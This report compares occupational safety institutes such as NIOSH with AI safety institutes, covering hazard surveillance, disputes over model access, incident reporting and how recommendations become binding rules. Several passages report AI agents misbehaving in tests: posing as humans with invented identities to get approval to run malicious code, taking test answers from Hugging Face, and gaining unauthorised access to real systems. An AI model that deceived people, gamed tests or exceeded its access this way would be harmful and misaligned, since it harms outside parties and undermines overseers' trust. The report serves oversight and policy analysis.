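# National Safety Research Institutes: How They Monitor Hazards, Inform Regulation and Train Practitioners

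## What a national safety research institute does, and where the model came from

A national safety research institute is a permanent public body that studies one class of hazard, advises regulators, and trains the people who deal with that hazard. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has done this for workplace injury and disease since 1971, and Britain, France, Germany and Quebec have similar institutes. Since November 2023, governments have also founded bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advise on their dangers, beginning with Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart. The workplace institutes deal mostly with hazards that have already been identified and measured, while the hazards of AI are still being identified. It is still unclear how much of the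 older institutes' design will work for AI.

### Hazard, risk and surveillance

Cutting, drilling or grinding stone releases a fine dust of crystalline silica, and people who breathe it for years can develop silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. The dust is a *hazard*, meaning something that can cause harm. *Risk* is the probability and severity of that harm, given people's exposure to the hazard. A mason who saws granite dry in a closed shed runs a high risk. Using a saw that sprays water on the blade lowers his risk, although the silica is just as harmful.

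An AI model that can find a weakness in a computer network and break in through it is a hazard in the same sense. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. A developer that restricts the model to a few vetted customers lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

*Surveillance* is the continuous collection and analysis of data on harm and exposure. For silica, that means collecting air samples from workplaces and chest X-rays of workers. For cyber attacks, it would include a running count of those in which AI played a part. Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months together, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls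 for global action*. Without a fixed definition of "AI-assisted", no one can tell whether such a rise reflects more attacks or more detection.

Much of what AI institutes do is *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. An evaluation measures the hazard, often before the public has used the model. The closest equivalent in occupational health is laboratory toxicology, in which scientists establish that a substance is poisonous without waiting for workers to fall ill. Evaluations do not measure how many people have been harmed.

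In this report, a *research institute* studies a hazard and recommends measures but cannot impose them, while a *regulator* makes or enforces binding rules. For example, NIOSH can work out the most silica dust a worker should breathe and publish the number as a recommended exposure limit (REL), which an employer may lawfully ignore. Only the regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), can set a permissible exposure limit (PEL), send inspectors and fine employers who exceed it.

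### Monitoring, policy and training

Monitoring comes first because the other work depends on it. NIOSH investigates workplaces at the request of employees, employers or unions, and studies deaths on the job. The Mine Act of 1977 also empowers it to screen coal miners for black lung disease with chest X-rays, but the layoffs that the US government announced in April 2025 included that programme's entire staff.

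Findings then have to reach the people who write the rules. NIOSH submits criteria documents to regulators, recommending ways to prevent a given disease or injury. It also publishes guidance for workers and employers, such as a pocket guide to chemical hazards. AISI advises policymakers more directly and less formally. In late November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham based his appearance before the committee on that advice. AISI will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

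The third task is training. NIOSH funds university centres for occupational health and certifies the physicians who read X-rays for the marks of silica, asbestos and coal dust. These physicians need a common standard because otherwise the surveillance figures would depend on who read the X-rays. A country also needs people trained to sample the air, since a dust limit is useless without them.

### From the Bureau of Mines to NIOSH and OSHA

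In the first decade of the twentieth century, more than 2,000 people died in American coal mines every year. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines within the Department of the Interior. The Bureau could do research and investigate but had no authority to inspect mines, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), today's mine regulator.

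The Bureau gained its powers gradually. An act of 7 May 1941, 31 years after the Bureau was founded, gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines but, as Forbes (1954) points out in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, no power to require compliance with their recommendations. In 1947 Congress passed the first federal safety standards for soft coal and lignite mines, but inspectors could only report violations to the operator and the state mine agency, and the standards lapsed after a year. Enforcement began with the act of 16 July 1952, which let the Bureau issue violation notices and order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. Even then, operators could be penalized only for defying such an order or refusing inspectors entry, not for violating a safety standard, and mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt until 1966.

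In 1973 the Secretary of the Interior separated enforcement from research by moving safety enforcement out of the Bureau and into its own agency. The Bureau was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources, and according to MSHA the move was meant to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. The Mine Act of 1977 then moved enforcement from the Interior Department to MSHA, in the Department of Labor. When the government dissolved the Bureau in 1995–96, its safety research went briefly to the Department of Energy and then, in 1997, to NIOSH.

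For workplaces in general, Congress had separated research from regulation from the start. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which President Nixon signed on 29 December 1970, created OSHA in the Department of Labor to make and enforce rules. It also created NIOSH, now part of the federal health department, to do research and recommend standards. NIOSH grew out of a federal industrial hygiene division that dated from 1914. It has regulatory power in at least one area, since it alone approves respirators such as the N95 mask and can revoke an approval.

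Other countries drew the line elsewhere, and the merits of separation remain in dispute. Four arrangements recur:

- NIOSH is a separate research institute, whose advice goes to a regulator in another department.
- Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) keeps its scientists and laboratories inside the regulator itself.
- Employers' and workers' representatives jointly govern France's Institut national de recherche et de sécurité (INRS) and Quebec's Institut de recherche Robert-Sauvé en santé et en sécurité du travail (IRSST).
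- Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) supports the expert committees that write the country's technical safety rules.

### The AI institutes

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small government team focused on the most advanced AI models. It was renamed in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type and examines what they share.

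The study found that the institutes were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Their main work was evaluating AI models. AISI, for instance, had tested whether models could help with cyber attacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could prompt them to bypass their safeguards. The study groups the work around these evaluations into three functions: research, standards, and cooperation with industry and other governments. It also reports that critics thought the institutes' concerns were too narrow, that they risked duplicating the work of existing standards bodies, and that they were perhaps too close to the companies they test.

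That list of core functions omits two things NIOSH does, surveillance of actual harm and training practitioners, although the grants and partnerships that Araujo and colleagues describe as building the field come close to training. Their account dates from October 2024 and is a better guide to what governments intended than to what the institutes went on to do. Only Britain had published substantial evaluation work by then, the American entries quote plans, and Japan had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

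The study takes a favourable view of the lack of powers. Small expert bodies could move fast because they avoided the procedure and political friction of regulation, and companies had reason to cooperate because a government they refused might legislate. That argument assumes the company decides who sees its models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access across the board. Still, the institute plainly had no legal means of insisting on access. Like the Bureau of Mines before 1941, it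 can examine only what the owner agrees to show. Its position may be weaker than the Bureau's, because Congress could open American mines by statute, while an act of Parliament would not easily reach an unreleased model in California.

Both institutes have since been renamed, and neither name now includes the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order in late September had directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but defined the new term, for now, as the same technologies,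 according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The latest name therefore does not by itself widen the centre's subject.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center evaluates models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assesses the systems of foreign adversaries. It must also guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad and help secure US dominance in international standards. The Bureau of Mines lost its enforcement work because it similarly combined protecting people with promoting an industry. CAISSI enforces nothing, so the conflict is milder, but it still evaluates the risks of products it is supposed to promote.

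The table gives the four institutes whose place in government and powers are best documented.

| Institute | Host body | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary agreements with developers | Cannot compel access to models | Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Decision of the Commerce Secretary (2025); voluntary agreements | Tests models that developers submit | NIST, autumn 2026 |
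| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Regulator with means of enforcement | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Japan: AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Set up under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |

The EU AI Office has an AI safety unit and evaluates models as the other AI safety bodies do, but unlike them it also enforces the law. This makes it closer to Britain's HSE than to NIOSH.

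In two rows, the host body is less settled than it looks. AISI calls itself a research organisation within the science department, but the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, announced its new vice-chair in September 2026, and the same appointment made her security adviser to an AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American case is more serious. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. El Comercio's *Crece la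 preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that critics fear the White House could alter or bury findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through its partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. A chemist might ask these questions for good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 models on them. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly, and models that recognised that a question could serve either purpose usually still answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

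### The international network

The institutes have shared a network since November 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

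The new name fits the work. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers the automated evaluation of language models and is meant for independent evaluators as well as governments. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose a test that fits the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model's best performance, and decide what records to keep. Without comparable settings, two institutes that allow the same model different numbers of attempts at a break-in will report different abilities, even if neither has made a mistake.

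NIOSH has long published a manual of standard methods for sampling and analysing contaminants in workplace air, and the network's guidance serves a similar purpose for AI. The guidance covers how to measure capabilities such as skill at cyber attack, a step that comes before setting limits. Others still have to decide what those limits should be.

Members are still working through basic questions of method. Most tests examine an AI model alone, but Singapore's institute has written on how to test the whole system, including its tools and surroundings. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they reach their results, except where details would help someone build a weapon or would leak test questions to developers. The American centre has national as well as scientific aims in taking part, and NIST (2026) announced in February that it would use the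 network's discussions to advocate for US interests. The members' next guidance will give particular attention to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision.

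## How the institute gets its information: surveillance, investigations and access

Agreed test methods help an institute only if it has access to what it wants to measure. Workplace institutes learn of harm from employers' records, medical screening, investigations of deaths, requests from workplaces and their own laboratories. American law keeps several of these sources open even against an employer's wishes. AI institutes depend mostly on tests that developers allow them to run.

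### Records, screening and investigations of deaths

American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, except in some low-hazard industries. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for labour data, surveys a sample of employers and calculates injury and illness rates for each industry. NIOSH uses these rates to decide where to look more closely. The rates depend on employers recording cases, but a short log makes an employer look better to clients and insurers. Workers who fear for their jobs may not report injuries. The logs also miss diseases that develop slowly. A mason who develops silicosis twenty years after he first sawed granite may have retired or changed employers several times, in which case no employer records his illness.

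NIOSH, OSHA and BLS asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to review these arrangements. The resulting report, *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health in the 21st Century* (2018), found that the separate systems together undercounted injuries and captured occupational disease especially poorly. Its recommendations included a household survey, which would ask workers directly, and routine recording of occupation and industry in health data, so that researchers could link diagnoses to types of work.

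BLS counts deaths more reliably because its staff match death certificates, compensation claims, government reports and news stories instead of relying on the employer alone. A death that one source misses will often turn up in another. NIOSH and several states then investigate selected deaths, such as falls or electrocutions, to work out what happened and how to prevent similar deaths. The investigators do not assign blame, and their reports leave out the names of the victim and the employer, which makes it easier for people to talk. The programme covers only certain kinds of fatal accident, so NIOSH learns nothing from it about disease or near misses.

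Medical screening can find disease before the patient notices it. The chest X-rays that NIOSH offers coal miners show both whether an individual has black lung and whether the disease is becoming more common. But working miners can decline, and the screening misses those who have left the industry. In 2016 a radiologist in eastern Kentucky told NIOSH that he was seeing a surprising number of miners with the most severe form of the disease. Investigators confirmed 60 cases seen at his practice over about 20 months, a cluster that the national screening programme had not found.

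NIOSH also runs toxicology laboratories, where scientists expose cells and animals to dusts and chemicals. These tests cannot show how much of a substance people breathe in a workshop, so someone has to measure that on site.

### The Health Hazard Evaluation

A Health Hazard Evaluation begins when someone at a workplace asks NIOSH to find out whether something there is making people ill. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the institute to act on written requests from employers and from employees' authorised representatives. A union can ask on behalf of its members. Without a union, an employee needs two colleagues' signatures, or none if the workplace has three employees or fewer. Requesters can have NIOSH keep their names from the employer.

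NIOSH staff first decide how to respond to the request. If existing research answers the question, they may write back with advice. They are more likely to visit the workplace when people have symptoms without an obvious cause, or when nobody has measured the exposure.

The act gives NIOSH the same authority as OSHA to enter a workplace, inspect it and question people in private. An owner can still refuse entry, and NIOSH must then ask a court for a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978, in a case about an OSHA inspector, that business owners may insist on one.

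Investigators meet managers and employee representatives and walk through the site. In a stone workshop, they might clip small pumps to the masons' clothing to sample the air the masons breathe during a shift. They might also check the ventilation, read the injury log and offer breathing tests.

Medical records can be harder to get. In 1978 workers at a Westinghouse plant in Trafford, Pennsylvania, complained of allergic reactions, and NIOSH asked for the records of employees who had worked with the suspected chemical. The company refused to release them without each employee's written consent. In 1980 a federal appeals court ordered Westinghouse to provide the records, on the condition that NIOSH first notified the employees and gave them a chance to object.

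NIOSH publishes its findings and sends them to the employer, the employees' representatives and OSHA. The employer must let the affected workers see them, usually by posting the report at the workplace for 30 days. NIOSH cannot issue orders or fines, so the employer does not have to follow its recommendations. But the recommendations are harder to ignore because the workers know what the investigators found and OSHA can send its own inspectors.

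NIOSH's evaluations depend on someone asking for them, and workers do not ask if they have never heard of NIOSH or expect the employer to guess who complained. A series of evaluations therefore cannot show how common a hazard is, but it can show that one exists and has sometimes revealed a hazard that nobody had recognised.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's Minister for AI, compared AISI's task with that of the 1833 factory inspectorate in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them, so in 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws need expert institutions behind them, and AISI has over a hundred technical experts. But the Factory Act of 1833 also let the inspectors enter any mill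 while it was running, and AISI has no comparable power.

### Testing AI models by agreement

The AI Security Institute lists access to leading models before their release among its resources, alongside its computing power and government funding. AI companies provide this access.

At its best, this access goes well beyond what a customer gets. A commercial model usually refuses dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only that version may learn how well it refuses but little about what it could do. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had given British and American government testers versions ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about. Anthropic said it had changed its safeguards in response to their findings.

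AISI cannot demand any of this. A developer can offer only the protected version or withhold its documents. It also chooses the launch date, which determines how long the testers have.

Access to a model before its release can also come rather late. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, according to Inc. Russia's account of the letter that AISI's directors sent to Burnham in November 2026. Governments may therefore learn what a model can do long after its developer has started using it. A NIOSH investigator can ask to see a process that a factory uses only internally, whereas AISI relies on developers to volunteer information about models they use only internally.

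After release, AISI can test a model as any customer can, which depends less on the developer's goodwill but normally means testing with the safeguards on. This works only if the model is on sale in Britain. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in effect barred foreign users from both, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Such a restriction can prevent testing both before and after release.

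The tests have revealed behaviour that an ordinary customer would probably not have found. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions during cyber security tests. One had invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions failed and AISI stopped them, and that the public could not use the versions under test. Yet by AISI's own account, some of the agents had directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. The tests had themselves exposed outsiders to the hazard under study, which gave AISI an incident of its own to report.

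### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. ITPro also cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

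AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about this that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was talking to Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

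On 24 September Politico broke the news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

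A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. It is fairly well established that the request was made, since the reporting has sources in both governments.

The request's effect on Mythos 5.1 is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to keep the model from British officials. Mint says only that the company appeared to have complied. The accounts do not say when the request was made, and Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Anthropic may have acted on the government's wishes or made its own commercial decision.

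On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The word "retain" suggests that access had never lapsed, but the press described it as restored. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report, called this a reversal of American policy and cited The Telegraph for the news that Narayan had lobbied for it.

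Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say in his announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or had tested the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and the first reports that access was back. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the speech gives almost six weeks.

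The Indian Express reported that Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### Incidents, near misses and informants

Tests show what a model can do under conditions the tester has chosen. To learn what happens elsewhere, an institute needs incident reports, and the law requires far more reporting of workplace incidents than of AI incidents. An American employer must tell OSHA of a work-related death within eight hours, and of an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24. British employers must also report certain "dangerous occurrences" in which nobody was hurt, such as the collapse of a crane, which reveals the same weakness whether or not it injures anyone.

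In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited weaknesses in a test environment and taken the answers to a test from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, The Indian Express reported, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber security test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Such rare cases would be very hard for outsiders to find if the developer did not search for them and publish the result, because the developer holds the logs.

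On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether the developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

In October the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, criticised the plans for setting no timetable and placing no obligation on developers. She said a reporting duty might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services.

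Polo's last objection is the most serious one for surveillance. A hospital network's operator may know about a break-in without knowing whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. When an attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, and 10 Downing Street pointed to its speed and nature, but the authorities were still investigating who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A developer could compare a victim's report with its own records of what its models had been doing. Collecting reports from both victims and developers would allow the kind of matching that makes the American count of workplace deaths more reliable.

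News of incidents can also be slow to emerge. CNA reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June and that Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to an AI institute. The international agreement Burnham is seeking would have developers everywhere report incidents quickly, but this is still only a proposal.

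Where nobody has a duty to report, institutes depend heavily on individuals who speak up. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards heard from AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak protection of whistleblowers,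 the lack of a legal power to access models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

An American worker who requests a Health Hazard Evaluation is better placed than an engineer who tells AISI that a laboratory is running a dangerous model internally. NIOSH can withhold the worker's name, federal law forbids the employer to retaliate, and investigators can measure the air themselves, so the case does not rest on one person's word. AISI may have no means of checking the engineer's claim. Better protection for whistleblowers would bring in more such leads, but AISI would still need access to follow them up.

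### Does voluntary access make companies more candid?

Defenders of voluntary access usually argue that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them. A developer that hands over an unprotected model and a list of known weaknesses gives the recipient evidence that could be used against it. If the recipient could fine the developer or block a launch, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to provide only what the law requires.

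There is some support for this. Anthropic's account of its work with government testers describes a degree of openness that would be hard to specify in a statute. AISI's November letter also drew on information from inside the companies. According to Inc. Russia, for instance, the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. But AISI acknowledged that much of the letter's data consisted of the developers' own estimates. Even a candid company can be wrong about itself, and an institute without a right to inspect has limited means of checking.

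A voluntary system also gets the least information from the companies with the most to hide, since they can decline to take part. Developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to evidence summarised by Society for Computers & Law. The companies that give AISI access may not be typical.

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 exposed a different weakness, which is that developers can stop granting access, and perhaps that a third party can prevent them from granting it. AISI did not get the model, even though De Zoete described a close working relationship with Anthropic, with daily conversations. If Anthropic was following the White House's wishes, the institute's good relations with the company made no difference. The episode does not show that developers are less than candid once they grant access.

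A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access. But that condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. Even under a broader law, the company would have faced a British demand that conflicted with an American request. Legal powers would help most when a developer refuses access for its own reasons rather than at another government's request.

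NIOSH's experience suggests that Britain could compel companies to give investigators access and still have them speak candidly. NIOSH has a legal right to enter workplaces but no power to punish, so employers can talk to its investigators more freely than to an OSHA inspector, though perhaps not entirely freely, because OSHA receives the report. Companies would also want guarantees of secrecy. The Westinghouse case showed that a judge can order disclosure and attach conditions to protect the people concerned, but the ruling came in 1980, two years after the workers had complained. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so hardly anyone would still be using a model after a two-year case. A right of access to models would need a deadline of days or weeks.

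## How a finding becomes a binding rule

A NIOSH recommendation becomes law only if OSHA adopts it, and the major standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took almost eight years on average. Germany's expert committees can move faster because the parties who would otherwise dispute a rule write it together. Findings about AI models can reach a developer or a prime minister within days, but they do not yet create any legal duty for the developer in Britain or at the federal level in the United States.

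### How NIOSH arrives at a recommended limit

NIOSH justifies a recommended exposure limit in a *criteria document*, a review of the research on one hazard. Its scientists collect the published studies of exposed workers and laboratory animals, judge how reliable the studies are, and estimate the risk. For a dust or vapour, they work out how much each worker in a study breathed and for how many years, compare disease rates at different exposures, and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to estimate the risk at lower exposures, where there would be too few extra cases to count directly.

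The document recommends an exposure limit (the REL), air sampling methods, medical checks and ways to keep the substance away from workers. Outside scientists review the draft before NIOSH publishes it.

The curve does not determine how much risk is tolerable. Since 2017, NIOSH's starting point for limiting exposure to a cancer-causing chemical has been the level at which it expects one extra case of cancer among 10,000 people who work with the chemical for 45 years. NIOSH does not have to prove that every industry could afford to meet the limit.

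NIOSH then sends its recommendation to OSHA, which has no legal duty to act on it or even to reply. The Mine Act of 1977 is stricter, giving the mine regulator 60 days to propose a rule, refer the recommendation to an advisory committee, or publish its reasons for doing neither.

### From recommendation to enforceable limit

OSHA's own procedure is much longer. The table follows the outline in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

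| Step | What happens | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | NIOSH sends OSHA a criteria document with an REL | NIOSH, if it finds the evidence too thin; OSHA, by not responding |
| Start | OSHA asks the public for information or puts the hazard on its agenda | OSHA, by dropping the subject, with or without an announcement |
| Preparation | OSHA assesses the risk, the costs and whether each industry can comply | Employers who refuse site visits; new political appointees with other priorities |
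| White House review | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) examines the draft | OMB, by holding the draft or sending it back |
| Proposal | OSHA publishes the draft, takes written comments and holds hearings | OSHA's leadership, for instance after a change of president |
| Final rule | OMB reviews the text again and OSHA publishes the PEL | OMB; Congress, by a resolution |
| Court review | Those whom the rule harms have 60 days to challenge it | A federal appeals court, then the Supreme Court |

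More than half of the time OSHA takes to make a rule passes before it publishes a proposal. The courts require it to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to meet a limit and can stay profitable while doing so. Its staff therefore have to learn how every affected industry uses a substance. They visit workplaces to find out, generally without using OSHA's inspection powers, so an employer can turn them away. A questionnaire survey of an industry takes at least a year to prepare and clear with OMB. If the rule would place a heavy burden on small businesses, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months.

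The hearings resemble a trial. An administrative law judge presides, and unions and trade associations can submit evidence and may cross-examine witnesses.

Officials told GAO that the political appointee who heads OSHA typically stays for about three years, so developing the average standard takes longer than two appointees' tenures. Rushing a rule can also cause problems. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a rule against strain injuries, instead of the usual five or so, and work on other standards suffered. OSHA finished the rule a year after proposing it. Congress then annulled it in 2001, under a law that forbids an agency to issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

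### The benzene decision and one death in a thousand

The Occupational Safety and Health Act also allows a court to uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole" supports it. Most federal agencies face an easier test, in which the court asks whether the rule is arbitrary or capricious. The U.S. Supreme Court added another requirement in 1980 in a case about benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol.

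OSHA took its first benzene limit, 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, from a voluntary industry standard in 1971. Three years later NIOSH noted signs that benzene might cause leukaemia, but it did not recommend a lower limit because all the known cases involved very high exposures. By August 1976 it considered the link proven. It still lacked data on how the risk changed with the dose, but in October it urged OSHA to cut the limit to 1 ppm by emergency order. In April 1977 an interim NIOSH study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, but it wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 ppm.

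OSHA issued the emergency order, and an appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. In February 1978 OSHA issued a permanent standard, again at 1 ppm. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet. It therefore did not estimate how many deaths lowering the limit from 10 to 1 ppm would prevent.

Five of the nine justices voted to strike the standard down. Four of them agreed that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that OSHA must first find that existing conditions pose a *significant risk*. Only three joined the part of the opinion that explains what might be significant. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly is not, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing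 petrol vapour significant. They added that this was no "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has used one death in a thousand over a 45-year working life as its benchmark ever since.

An estimate from the case shows how the comparison works. An industry witness testified that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years that comes to:

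2 deaths ÷ 30,000 workers ÷ 6 years × 45 years = 0.0005, or 0.5 deaths per 1,000 workers

This is half the benchmark, so OSHA would have struggled to call the risk significant on the industry's figures. OSHA cited a study that found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years. That is nearly 12 per 1,000, far above the benchmark, but those workers had breathed more benzene than was usual by 1978. The true risk at 10 ppm probably lay between the two figures, and OSHA had declined to estimate it. The three justices would have let OSHA rely on reputable scientific opinion and err on the side of protection, provided the agency showed that a significant risk was more likely than not.

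OSHA produced a risk assessment and issued a new standard in September 1987. The limit was 1 ppm, the same as in 1978.

The benchmark is a judgement about how much risk people may be asked to accept. According to a National Academies report, workers are presumed to accept more risk than people who gain little or nothing from it, because the work earns them a living. NIOSH's starting point of one case in 10,000 is ten times stricter than the benchmark, so a REL can be lower than a PEL even when both agencies interpret the science the same way. Patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack gain nothing from the risk, so a legislature would have little reason to apply the workplace figure to them.

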